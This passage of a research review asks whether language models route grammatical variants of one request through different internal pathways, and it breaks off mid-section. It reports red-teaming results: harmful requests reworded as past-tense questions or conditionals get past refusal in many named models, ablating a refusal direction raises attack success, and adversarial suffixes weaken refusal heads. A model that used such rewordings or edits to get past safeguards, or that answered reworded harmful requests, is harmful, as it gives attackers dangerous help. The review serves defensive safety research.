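# Whether Language Models Process Grammatical Variants of the Same Request Through Different Internal Pathways

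## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train such models further so that they answer requests and refuse harmful ones. One and the same request can reach a model in many grammatical forms. Here is a harmless one in eight:

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| Imperative | Explain how to prune a rose bush. |
| Declarative | I would like to know how to prune a rose bush. |
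| Conditional | If someone wanted to prune a rose bush, how would they go about it? |
| Nominalized | An explanation of rose-bush pruning. |
| Present question | How do people prune a rose bush? |
| Past question | How did people prune a rose bush? |
| Future question | How will people prune a rose bush? |
| Passive question | How is a rose bush pruned? |

A gardener would give much the same answer to all eight. Does a language model do the same internal work on all of them?

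The question matters because a model that refuses a harmful command will sometimes answer the same request in another grammatical form. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in all 16 models tested. In an appendix, the researchers tried circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own activations (the numbers it computes internally) on harmful requests. Commands triggered the defence, while the other forms mostly drew an ordinary refusal. This led them to suggest that syntactic variants "may be processed via different internal pathways", but they did not test this.

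An internal pathway is the set of model components and connections through which an input causes a given output. If commands and questions use different pathways, a safeguard designed for one pathway may miss requests that use the other. If a safeguard works on only one form even though both share a pathway, the cause must be something else, such as how strongly each form activates the shared components, and the problem would need a different fix.

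### The eight forms

The forms come from four grammatical categories. Mood marks a sentence as a command, a question, a statement or a hypothetical. Tense places an event in the present, past or future. Voice determines whether the actor is the subject ("people prune") or is left out ("is pruned"). Nominalization replaces the verb with a noun, so the sentence can leave out who does what to whom.

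Klerings and colleagues made four of the eight variants questions so that the effects of mood and tense could be separated. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier shown that models stop refusing many harmful commands when these are reworded as past-tense questions, but that rewording changes mood and tense together. Comparing a present-tense question with the command shows the effect of mood, and comparing it with the past-tense question shows the effect of tense. The set is entirely in English. It leaves out the subjunctive, because the conditional already covers its hypothetical sense; indirect speech, because it suits first-person requests poorly; and embedded clauses, because they mostly add context around an unchanged main clause.

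The rewordings are meant to keep the request the same, and they mostly do. But "How did people prune a rose bush?" could be a question about history, and a paragraph on Victorian gardens would be a reasonable reply. Some difference in how a model handles the eight forms would therefore not be a fault.

### From a prompt to a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one vector at a time). If xᵢ is the vector at position i when a layer begins, the layer does this:

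yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

The running vector at each position is the residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a communication channel that all the components share. Each component reads the stream and adds its result, as the plus signs in the formulas indicate, rather than overwriting what is there. Whatever an early layer contributes therefore stays available to later layers unless some component cancels it.

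Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks process the information at each position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a head brings "Golden Gate" into the residual stream at the position of "Bridge", and the MLP block then combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Attention at position i covers only positions 1 to i, so the vector at "rose" in the passive question cannot contain information about the question mark at the end. Only the last positions can draw on the whole prompt, which is why most researchers who study refusal examine the vectors there. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

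The model therefore treats the eight forms differently in one sense, because their tokens start out as different vectors and its attention heads have different positions to attend to. The suggestion about pathways is interesting only if the forms also differ in which components turn the request into an answer or a refusal.

Chat software wraps the user's request in a template. One marker before the request opens the user's turn, and markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) calls everything after the request the post-instruction tokens. For a given model, these tokens are the same whatever the user asks and however the user phrases it. They come last in the prompt, so the reply starts from them.

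There is good evidence that these few tokens contribute substantially to refusal. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue from experiments on several models that safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in this template region. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, deleted the post-instruction tokens from harmful prompts. Refusal rates fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama-2 7B, from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama-3 8B and from 98 to 81.3 per cent in Qwen2 7B. Most refusals survived the deletion in all three models, so the template cannot be the only place where refusal arises. Part of the drop may also come from the unusual format, since a chat model is seldom trained on requests without their closing markers.

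Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) prints a template in which a marker that opens the chain of thought comes directly after the post-instruction tokens, and the answer begins only after the chain of thought closes. The template experiment of Zhao and colleagues used ordinary chat models, so its result may not apply to reasoning models.

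### How models learn to refuse

After pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection, a model does not consistently refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In the open dataset behind Tulu-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, such safety examples make up about a tenth of the fine-tuning data. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour the better of two replies, and reinforcement learning rewards replies that score well.

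This kind of training rewards a model for refusing the example requests but doesn't specify which property of a request should trigger refusal. If most of those requests are commands, the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests phrased as commands" fit the examples about equally well.

To measure how lopsided the data is, Klerings and colleagues took the post-training datasets of three open model families (Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3) and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 59 to 87 per cent, depending on the family and the training stage, and 96 to 97 per cent of the sentences were in the active voice. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples were more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest, yet these models are sensitive to grammar too. *Mood Matters* attributes this to the bias in the remaining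 data, which it says is strong enough to outweigh the balance in the safety examples. That is plausible, but counting commands and questions cannot establish it.

### The refusal direction

Most later work on how models refuse internally builds on the 2024 experiments of Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their idea was that a concept may correspond to a direction in the residual stream, so that moving the residual stream vector along that direction adds more of the concept.

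To find the direction for refusal they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction position. For each combination of layer and position they then took the difference of the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. They then tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind to find the one that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while changing as little else as possible. They kept the best one for each model.

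Removing r means subtracting each activation's component along r, at every layer and position, so that the model can no longer represent that direction. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but with r removed they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

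The same removal can be built permanently into a model's weights. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, this raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7 to 79.2 per cent. For Llama-2 7B, the rate rose from zero to only 22.6 per cent with its default system prompt (the standing text a developer places before the conversation), but reached 79.9 per cent without that prompt. The edit did little damage to performance on other tests. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which touches on conspiracies and stereotypes, fell by between 1 and 3.5 points.

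A smaller experiment in the same work bears more directly on pathways. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token. On a plain harmful request, these heads attend mainly to the request. When the request was followed by an adversarial suffix (a string of near-nonsense that an algorithm had tuned to defeat refusal), their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to the direction fell sharply. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect. So a change in wording can greatly reduce the contribution of the relevant heads, at least in this model and with this suffix. Such a suffix is very different from a change of tense, so the result does not establish that grammatical changes have the same effect.

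The direction's meaning is less clear than its name suggests. The models refused the same instructions that were harmful, so the difference of averages mixes harm with refusal, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger". The training instructions also seem to be mostly commands, as are four of the five samples printed from each of the two training sets. A direction estimated largely from commands may well govern refusal of questions too, but these experiments did not test whether questions activate it in the same way.

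*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this recipe, with 450 prompts of each kind, and scales the resulting vector to length one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on the "single direction" in the 2024 paper's title. It sorts refusals into 11 groups, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals because the model lacks a capability and refusals of requests that are too vague. Each group yields its own direction, and related groups yield more similar ones. Steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction leaves other components of refusal in place. This evidence suggests that the 2024 vector is one effective way to control refusal but captures only part of the mechanism.

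### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether some piece of information can be read from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, trace the method's rise to studies of the late 2010s that recovered syntactic categories, semantic roles and even sentence length from a network's layers. The probe in *Mood Matters* is about as simple as probes get. It averages a prompt's activations over all token positions, then compares the result with the average for known harmful prompts and the average for known benign ones:

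score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, benign average)

Here h is the prompt's activation vector, and cos is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point the same way. The probe computes this at every layer, takes the mean, and labels the prompt harmful if the mean is zero or more.

Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs and observing how its output changes. Both of the 2024 interventions on the refusal direction are examples. Any change to the residual stream can turn an answer to a borderline prompt into a refusal, so a direction's effect is informative only if it is larger than that of random directions. Steering can also be too strong. Klerings and colleagues found that steering harder along a feature raised the refusal signal up to a point and then lowered it, which they attributed to corrupted activations and a drift off the topic.

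Probes and steering both need a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds its own. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), and then x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first step encodes x as a list f of latent activations, where σ is a function that sets many of them to zero. The second step rebuilds x from f. Training penalises the gap between x and x̂ and also penalises every active latent, so only a few are active for any one input. The columns of W₂ are the learned directions, and they far outnumber the entries of x. Many latents are interpretable, though some have no clear meaning. For example, one latent in the fifth layer of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, has a label about imperative verbs and commands. Another language model wrote that label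 from examples, and such labels are coarse summaries.

A model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from its activations. If a probe recovers the past tense from a middle layer, the information is present there, but it may play no part in whether the model refuses. Barez and colleagues therefore hold that a probe supports a causal claim only once someone has intervened on the direction it found and seen the model's behaviour change.

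Interventions also have a limit, according to the same survey. Showing that a change to the activations alters behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism that normally produces that behaviour. For example, adding the refusal direction might make a model refuse both a command and a question. This could happen whether the two forms normally reach that direction by the same route or by different ones.

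## How refusal changes when only the grammar changes

### The past-tense result of 2024

In 2024, most leading chat models answered many harmful requests when these were reworded as questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a past-tense question 20 times. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the 20 replies was unsafe. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered. R2D2 is a research model with extra training against adversarial strings.

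| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past question (GPT-4 as judge) | Past question (Llama-3 70B as judge) | Future question (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
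| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

Part of the effect comes from trying 20 times. With a single past-tense question, GPT-4o answered 57 per cent of the requests, still far above the 1 per cent for direct requests. Repetition helps an attacker even when the wording stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request and measured a success rate of 100 per cent by keyword matching and 50 per cent by a stricter evaluator. For one family of attacks, the same two methods gave 96 and 2.7 per cent. Success rates are therefore not comparable between studies that use different judges and numbers of attempts, and it is more useful to compare grammatical forms within one study.

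Questions about the future got past refusal less often than questions about the past on every model, and hardly ever on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guessed that refusal training might contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models might treat the past as harmless history. Later results on open models make the guess about training data less likely, because those models refuse hypotheticals less often than any other form.

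Past-tense questions avoided refusal most often when they were about hacking, fraud or economic harm. They worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that mark them as harmful whatever the grammar.

### Eight forms in sixteen models

Klerings and colleagues started from the same 100 harmful requests, all commands, and added 100 harmless requests that look harmful. Llama-3.3 70B wrote the seven other forms of each. The researchers then tested two model sizes from each of eight open families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every harmful prompt ten times, and the researchers counted a prompt as producing harmful output if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

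The judge was WildGuard, an open classifier that labels whether an answer complies and whether it is harmful. On 120 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 91.7 per cent of the time (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labelled an answer as a refusal when a person had labelled it as compliance, so the reported compliance rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

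Across the 16 models, the rise from the command to the worst form ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. The conditional was the worst form in every model. Picking the worst of seven forms inflates the difference somewhat, since one of them will look bad by chance. Klerings and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the prompts 10,000 times and picking the worst form again each time, and the rise remained in every model. The larger model had the larger rise in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families, so larger models were not reliably safer.

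The most complete breakdown by grammatical form comes from Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model the researchers used for their experiments on model internals. It gave one answer per prompt.

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless look-alikes refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 0 | 25 |
| Declarative | 2 | 30 |
| Passive question | 10 | 8 |
| Present question | 11 | 16 |
| Future question | 12 | 16 |
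| Past question | 17 | 17 |
| Nominalized | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 |

With ten sampled answers per prompt, the gap between command and conditional in this model grows from 24 to 60 points.

The table separates the effects of mood and tense, which the 2024 rewording had combined. Turning the command into a present-tense question adds 11 harmful answers per 100 requests, and putting that question in the past tense adds six more. So in this model, about two thirds of the "past-tense" effect comes from phrasing the request as a question. The second increase is small, but Klerings and colleagues report both increases as a general finding. The future tense and the passive voice make almost no difference here compared with the present-tense question.

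Gemma-2 2B also refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones most often when they are phrased as commands or declaratives. It is therefore more likely to refuse anything suspicious in these two forms, whether or not it is harmful. This looks more like a lower threshold for refusal than a failure to tell harmful from harmless, although behaviour alone cannot establish what happens inside the model.

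Test sets that contain only commands cannot show these effects. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *SORRY-Bench* that AdvBench, a widely used set, contains only commands, and they cited earlier work in which models refused at different rates depending on whether a request was phrased as a command or a question. They wrote their own 440 unsafe requests as commands and added 20 rewordings of each, one of them a question. Most of the other rewordings change far more than grammar, for example by translating or encoding the request.

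### Are the variants the same request?

These comparisons isolate the effect of grammar only if the forms ask for the same thing, and sometimes they don't. A past-tense question can be a question about history. A conditional asks how someone would do a task, so a rough outline is a fair answer. The problem is worst when the original command asks the model to write something. "Write a poem in praise of roses" might become "How did people praise roses?", and a good answer to that question contains no poem. The example rewordings that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave to GPT-3.5 Turbo include such a change.

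Some of their results are consistent with the reworded request asking for less. Past-tense questions usually got past refusal when the request called for general know-how, but sometimes failed when it was highly specific, such as one for a poem about a particular event. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, complied with 84 and 78 per cent of the requests by GPT-4's judgement, but many of the answers were of limited use to an attacker. For instance, a model might explain in general terms how to write a certain kind of article without writing it.

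One good control in the 2024 study is that its two language-model judges compared each answer with the original request, not the reworded one, so an answer that only recounted history should have failed. The Llama-3 70B judge, whose instructions also required specific details, still counted 65 per cent of the requests as answered by GPT-4o, so many past-tense questions evidently produced what the original command had asked for. But when Llama-3 8B was the model tested, the rate drops from 27 to 9 per cent under this judge, so the share of vague answers seems to vary a lot between models.

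The eight-form study has weaker controls for whether two variants ask for the same thing. Klerings and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve the meaning, but they checked samples of its output only for correct grammar and the intended form. They report no human ratings of whether the meaning stayed the same. WildGuard can't replace those ratings, because a compliant, harmful answer can still contain less than the command asked for.

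The order of refusal rates in Gemma-2 2B gives the objection some support. Changing a question's voice barely alters its meaning or the refusal rate. The conditional and nominalized forms change the request more, since they can omit the action itself or the person who wants the information, and the model answers them most often. The model refuses declaratives almost as reliably as commands. A declarative is grammatically no closer to a command than a question is, but "I would like to know how to" states outright that the user wants the information. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and declaratives may share a more explicit statement of harmful intent. If so, the model may be responding to how plainly the user expresses a wish, which is a matter of meaning as much as grammar.

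The objection cannot easily explain the whole effect, however. "Explain how to prune a rose bush" and "How do people prune a rose bush?" call for the same answer, yet changing the command to a present-tense question produces the larger part of the past-tense effect in Gemma-2 2B. The two forms are clearly equivalent only when the request is for an explanation. The published rates do not separate those requests from requests for a piece of writing, so it is unclear how large the gap would be among pairs that people agree are equivalent.

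### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues trace the gap to post-training data in which most requests are commands. The Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 checkpoints they tested are already sensitive to grammar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages widen the gap for some forms and narrow it for others.

The share of commands in the supervised fine-tuning data does not alone predict which models are most sensitive to grammar. The share is 87 per cent for Olmo-3, 73 per cent for Tulu-3 and 59 per cent for Apertus, yet Apertus 8B has the widest gap of all 16 models. The count covers only commands and questions, so it gives no figure for conditionals, the form with the highest success rates. A training experiment is better evidence because the model families differ in many ways besides grammar.

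The researchers fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 8B base model, which has had no refusal training, three times on a tenth of the Tulu-3 fine-tuning data. One run had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased only as commands, and one had safety examples in a mixture of forms. Safety examples made up about 1 per cent of the data, and the rest stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at least once in ten attempts.

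| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Declarative | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Nominalized | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Safety examples phrased as commands only partly carry over to questions. They cut the success rate of present-tense questions from 69 to 38 per cent but hardly affect conditional ones. Safety examples in a mix of grammatical forms cut the success rate of conditional questions from 85 to 8 per cent, and that of every kind of question to 13 per cent or less. So the grammatical form of a few safety examples can strongly affect which requests a model refuses.

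Mixing the forms narrows the gap a great deal, but commands go from the safest form to the weakest, with the rate rising from zero to 23 per cent. Klerings and colleagues attribute this rise to the mixture having fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and to the other 99 per cent of the data, still mostly commands, which keeps rewarding the model for following them. They think the effect might shrink with more data.

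Safety examples phrased as commands widened the gap in answer rates between commands and conditionals to 85 points, but they don't explain all of it. The model trained without safety examples already answered only 38 per cent of the commands and 90 per cent of the conditionals, a gap of 52 points. That gap may come from pretraining or from the ordinary fine-tuning data. It could also reflect the difference in meaning, if a general question is easier to answer harmfully than a demand for a finished product.

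A similar remedy worked in 2024 but had side effects. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested it on the other 50 requests.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense questions answered | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
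| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The drop from 24 per cent to zero came with refusals of roughly one in five harmless look-alikes. Klerings and colleagues report that the run with mixed forms scored within three points of the run with commands only on knowledge, instruction following, arithmetic and common sense. None of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests, so part of the gain might come from the model refusing more requests of every kind when they aren't phrased as commands.

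### Templates and styles

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn accidental links between topics and syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training text. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, using a different template for each area. The models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the template they had learned for that area, but only 40 to 51 per cent in a template from another area. They gave the original answer nearly as often when a word in the familiar template was replaced with its opposite, even though this should have changed the answer. Sentence structure can evidently override meaning when the training data ties that structure closely to a topic.

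Shaib and colleagues' test on refusal is less clear. They took 1,000 harmful requests, of which OLMo-2 7B normally refused 40 per cent, and added before each one an instruction from a part of the training data that contains no refusals. The refusal rate fell to 2.5 per cent. Because this adds text to the request, it is not a rewording like the eight forms. Grammar was also probably not the main cause, since the large drop depended on the instruction's exact words. The refusal rate was 35.7 per cent when they kept the instruction's grammar but swapped in synonyms, and 34.9 per cent when they paraphrased it and so changed the grammar. Adding an instruction from maths exercises raised the rate to 48.1 per cent.

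In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and removed the phrases that set the format of the answer, such as "create a list of", leaving only the words that name the topic. They checked the shortened requests with a model that tests whether one text follows from another, and inspected 100 by hand. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 complied with the full requests more often than with the shortened ones.

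This result only appears to contradict the finding that commands are the safest form, because the two studies compare different things. Xiao and colleagues compare commands such as "create a list of healthy snacks" with bare phrases such as "healthy snacks". A bare phrase doesn't ask for anything in particular, so a model can reasonably reply with a definition or a warning. The nominalized form in the eight-form study still names the kind of text the user wants. The result of Xiao and colleagues is therefore open to the objection about meaning.

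There is a deeper disagreement about causes. Two accounts both start from the fact that some forms are more common than others in training data, but they predict opposite effects. Xiao and colleagues found that in OLMo models the phrases that raised compliance were also more common in the instruction data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on harmless requests for lists or poems, the model became more likely to answer harmful requests in the same style. This evidence suggests that a form common in harmless training data should make a model more compliant. Klerings and colleagues argue instead that a model's refusal works best in the form most common in its training data.

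One way to reconcile them is to suppose that refusal depends on how often training pairs a form with a refusal and how often with help. This would explain why commands became the weakest form in the run with mixed safety examples, but it fits the real datasets badly. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, questions make up a larger share of the safety examples than of the remaining data, so a question is more likely than a command to be a safety example. If refusal followed those proportions, these models would refuse questions more readily than commands, but they do the opposite. This does not rule the idea out, because some safety examples may not be refusals and the count leaves out conditionals and nominalized requests. Still, the composition of the data does not yet explain why these models refuse commands more readily.

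### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested the frontier language models of 2026 by changing only the grammar of a request. The eight-form study used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, all from 2025 or earlier.

Related tests give only a rough idea of what a test of grammar alone might find. *JailMeter* (2026) compares 11 known attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, judges the answers against the original intent, and reports lower success on newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that single persuasive rewordings, some of them hypothetical, drew harmful answers from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in 0.4 to 7.6 per cent of cases, with the highest rate on the newest model. Such rewordings add arguments and roles, so a low rate does not show that these models treat a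 command and a plain question alike.

Reasoning before answering does not guarantee a safe response either. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched Qwen3's thinking mode on and off without changing the model's weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, although the increase at the largest size was small. The comparison did not test the effect of grammar.

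Tense has been tested on recent proprietary systems, but only on image generators. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, reports that simple past-tense rewordings were much less effective than rewordings that also changed the content, though the success rates in the abstract and the results do not match.

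## What would count as a different internal pathway

A model can refuse a request phrased as a command and answer the same request phrased as a conditional, even if both pass through exactly the same components. Different replies alone are therefore not evidence of different pathways.

### Same pathway, different reply

Imagine a model, far simpler than any real one, in which one component measures how harmful a request is and another measures how much it sounds like a command. The model combines the two and refuses when the total reaches 1.2:

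refusal score = harm + 0.6 × imperative signal

Suppose a request has a harm value of 0.8. Phrased as a command, it has an imperative signal of 1 and scores 1.40, so the model refuses. Phrased as a conditional, it has an imperative signal of 0.2 and scores 0.92, so the model answers. Both forms go through the same two components and the same sum, and only the size of the imperative signal differs.

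This single pathway also reproduces two findings on real models. First, Gemma-2 2B refuses harmless look-alikes more often as commands than as conditionals. In the invented model, a look-alike with a harm value of 0.65 likewise scores higher as a command (1.25) than as a conditional (0.77). Second, commands set off circuit breakers, while other forms mostly did not. If a defence scrambles the activations once the score reaches 1.5, a request with a harm value of 1.1 sets it off as a command (1.70) but gets only an ordinary refusal as a conditional (1.22). Real models may not work this way, but the circuit-breaker result fits one pathway as well as it fits two.

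A second model could have two harm detectors. One responds only to commands and outputs harm + 0.6. The other responds only to conditionals and outputs harm + 0.12. The model adds the two outputs and refuses when the total reaches 1.2. It gives every command and every conditional the same score as the first model does, so researchers could not tell the two models apart by studying only their replies.

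An intervention can show whether the internal pathways differ. The experimenter runs each model on the request with a harm value of 0.8, but replaces one detector's output with what it would be for a completely harmless request in the same form.

| Intervention | Command | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None (either model) | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| One-detector model: replace the harm detector's output | 0.60 | 0.12 |
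| Two-detector model: replace the command detector's output | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Two-detector model: replace the conditional detector's output | 1.40 | 0.12 |

A single replacement lowers both scores by 0.8 in the one-detector model, whereas each replacement in the two-detector model lowers only one score. The experiment needs a graded measure because the conditional gets an answer in every row, so recording only whether the model refused would miss the changes in the conditional's score.

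Copying the imperative signal, or the command detector's output, from the command version of the request to the conditional version makes either model refuse, so inducing refusal this way would not distinguish the two models.

### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "different internal pathways" can stand for at least four claims, which predict different experimental results.

| Claim | Testable prediction |
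|---|---|
| The activations differ | A probe can tell a command from a conditional. |
| One mechanism receives a weaker signal | The same components matter for both forms, and strengthening the weak signal in a conditional brings the refusal back. |
| Partly different components feed a shared final stage | Disabling late components affects both forms, but some earlier components matter for only one. |
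| The components are largely distinct | Disabling the components behind refusal of commands leaves refusal of conditionals mostly intact, and vice versa. |

The activations are bound to differ, as they would between a question about roses and a question about tulips.

A weaker signal can still produce sizeable internal differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a comparable case in Pythia, a family of small open models. The models received a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and had to predict the next word. Their predictions settled 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. Despite this difference, the study found no sign of a separate mechanism for rare words. When the researchers moved the internal state from a rare-word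 prompt into a common-word prompt, the model usually predicted the word that state should produce. This worked at least 94 per cent of the time in all but the smallest model, almost exactly as often as swaps between prompts of similar word frequency.

The difference between pathways that share a final stage and pathways with largely distinct components is one of degree. The invented two-detector model has separate detectors but one threshold. Real models convert the last vector into token probabilities the same way for every prompt, so two pathways can be distinct only up to some depth. Swapping activations near the end cannot show where the pathways join, because the swap would work however the model had arrived at those activations.

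### Activation patching

The replacements in the invented models are examples of activation patching, which takes three runs. The first run uses a clean prompt, here a harmful request. The second uses a corrupted prompt that lacks the property of interest, here a harmless request in the same grammatical form. The third uses the clean prompt again, but one component's activation comes from the corrupted run. The component's importance is the resulting change in some output measure Y:

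S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted one, and Mₑ is the activation of component or connection e. For refusal, Y could be the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusal. In the one-detector model, S for the harm detector is −0.8 for both forms.

Putting a component's corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting its clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

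The components an experiment identifies depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, so any claim about a pathway is relative to a particular comparison. Using a harmless request in the same form identifies components that carry information about harm, while using the same harmful request in another form identifies components that carry information about grammar. In the one-detector model, the second comparison would identify the imperative signal but miss the harm detector, because the detector's value is the same in both prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted prompts with random noise and found that the components they identified in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, changed with the amount of noise.

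### EAP-IG

Researchers usually want to identify the connections between components as well as the components themselves. They treat the model as a graph with a node for each attention head and MLP block, and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges, and Llama-3.1 8B has about a million. Patching every edge separately over hundreds of prompts is too slow, so most researchers estimate each edge's effect instead.

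A common method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set out the calculation, which goes as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and record how the activation on each edge differs between them.
2. Blend the two prompts' starting vectors in K equal steps, from corrupted to clean: xₖ = x′ + (k/K)(x − x′).
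3. At each step, compute the gradient of Y with respect to each edge's activation, which is how fast Y would change if that activation changed slightly.
4. Average the gradients over the steps, multiply by the difference from step 1, and add up the entries of the vector.
5. Average each edge's score over all pairs of prompts, keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, and drop any that no longer connect to anything.

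Steps 1 to 4 give the following score for an edge with activation entries aᵢ:

score(e) = Σᵢ [aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)] × (1/K) Σₖ ∂Y(xₖ)/∂aᵢ

The inner sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1. The score approximates the patching effect S(e) with its sign reversed. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the gradient at only one point, which can be misleading when Y has levelled off there, because the gradient is then close to zero even for an important edge.

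Some of the uncertainty in these scores comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With plain EAP, the variation often exceeded the average. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to EAP-IG weighting every step equally. They instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, and find circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts change.

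### Faithfulness

Once a method has selected a circuit, researchers test whether it does the model's work. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this standard measure of faithfulness:

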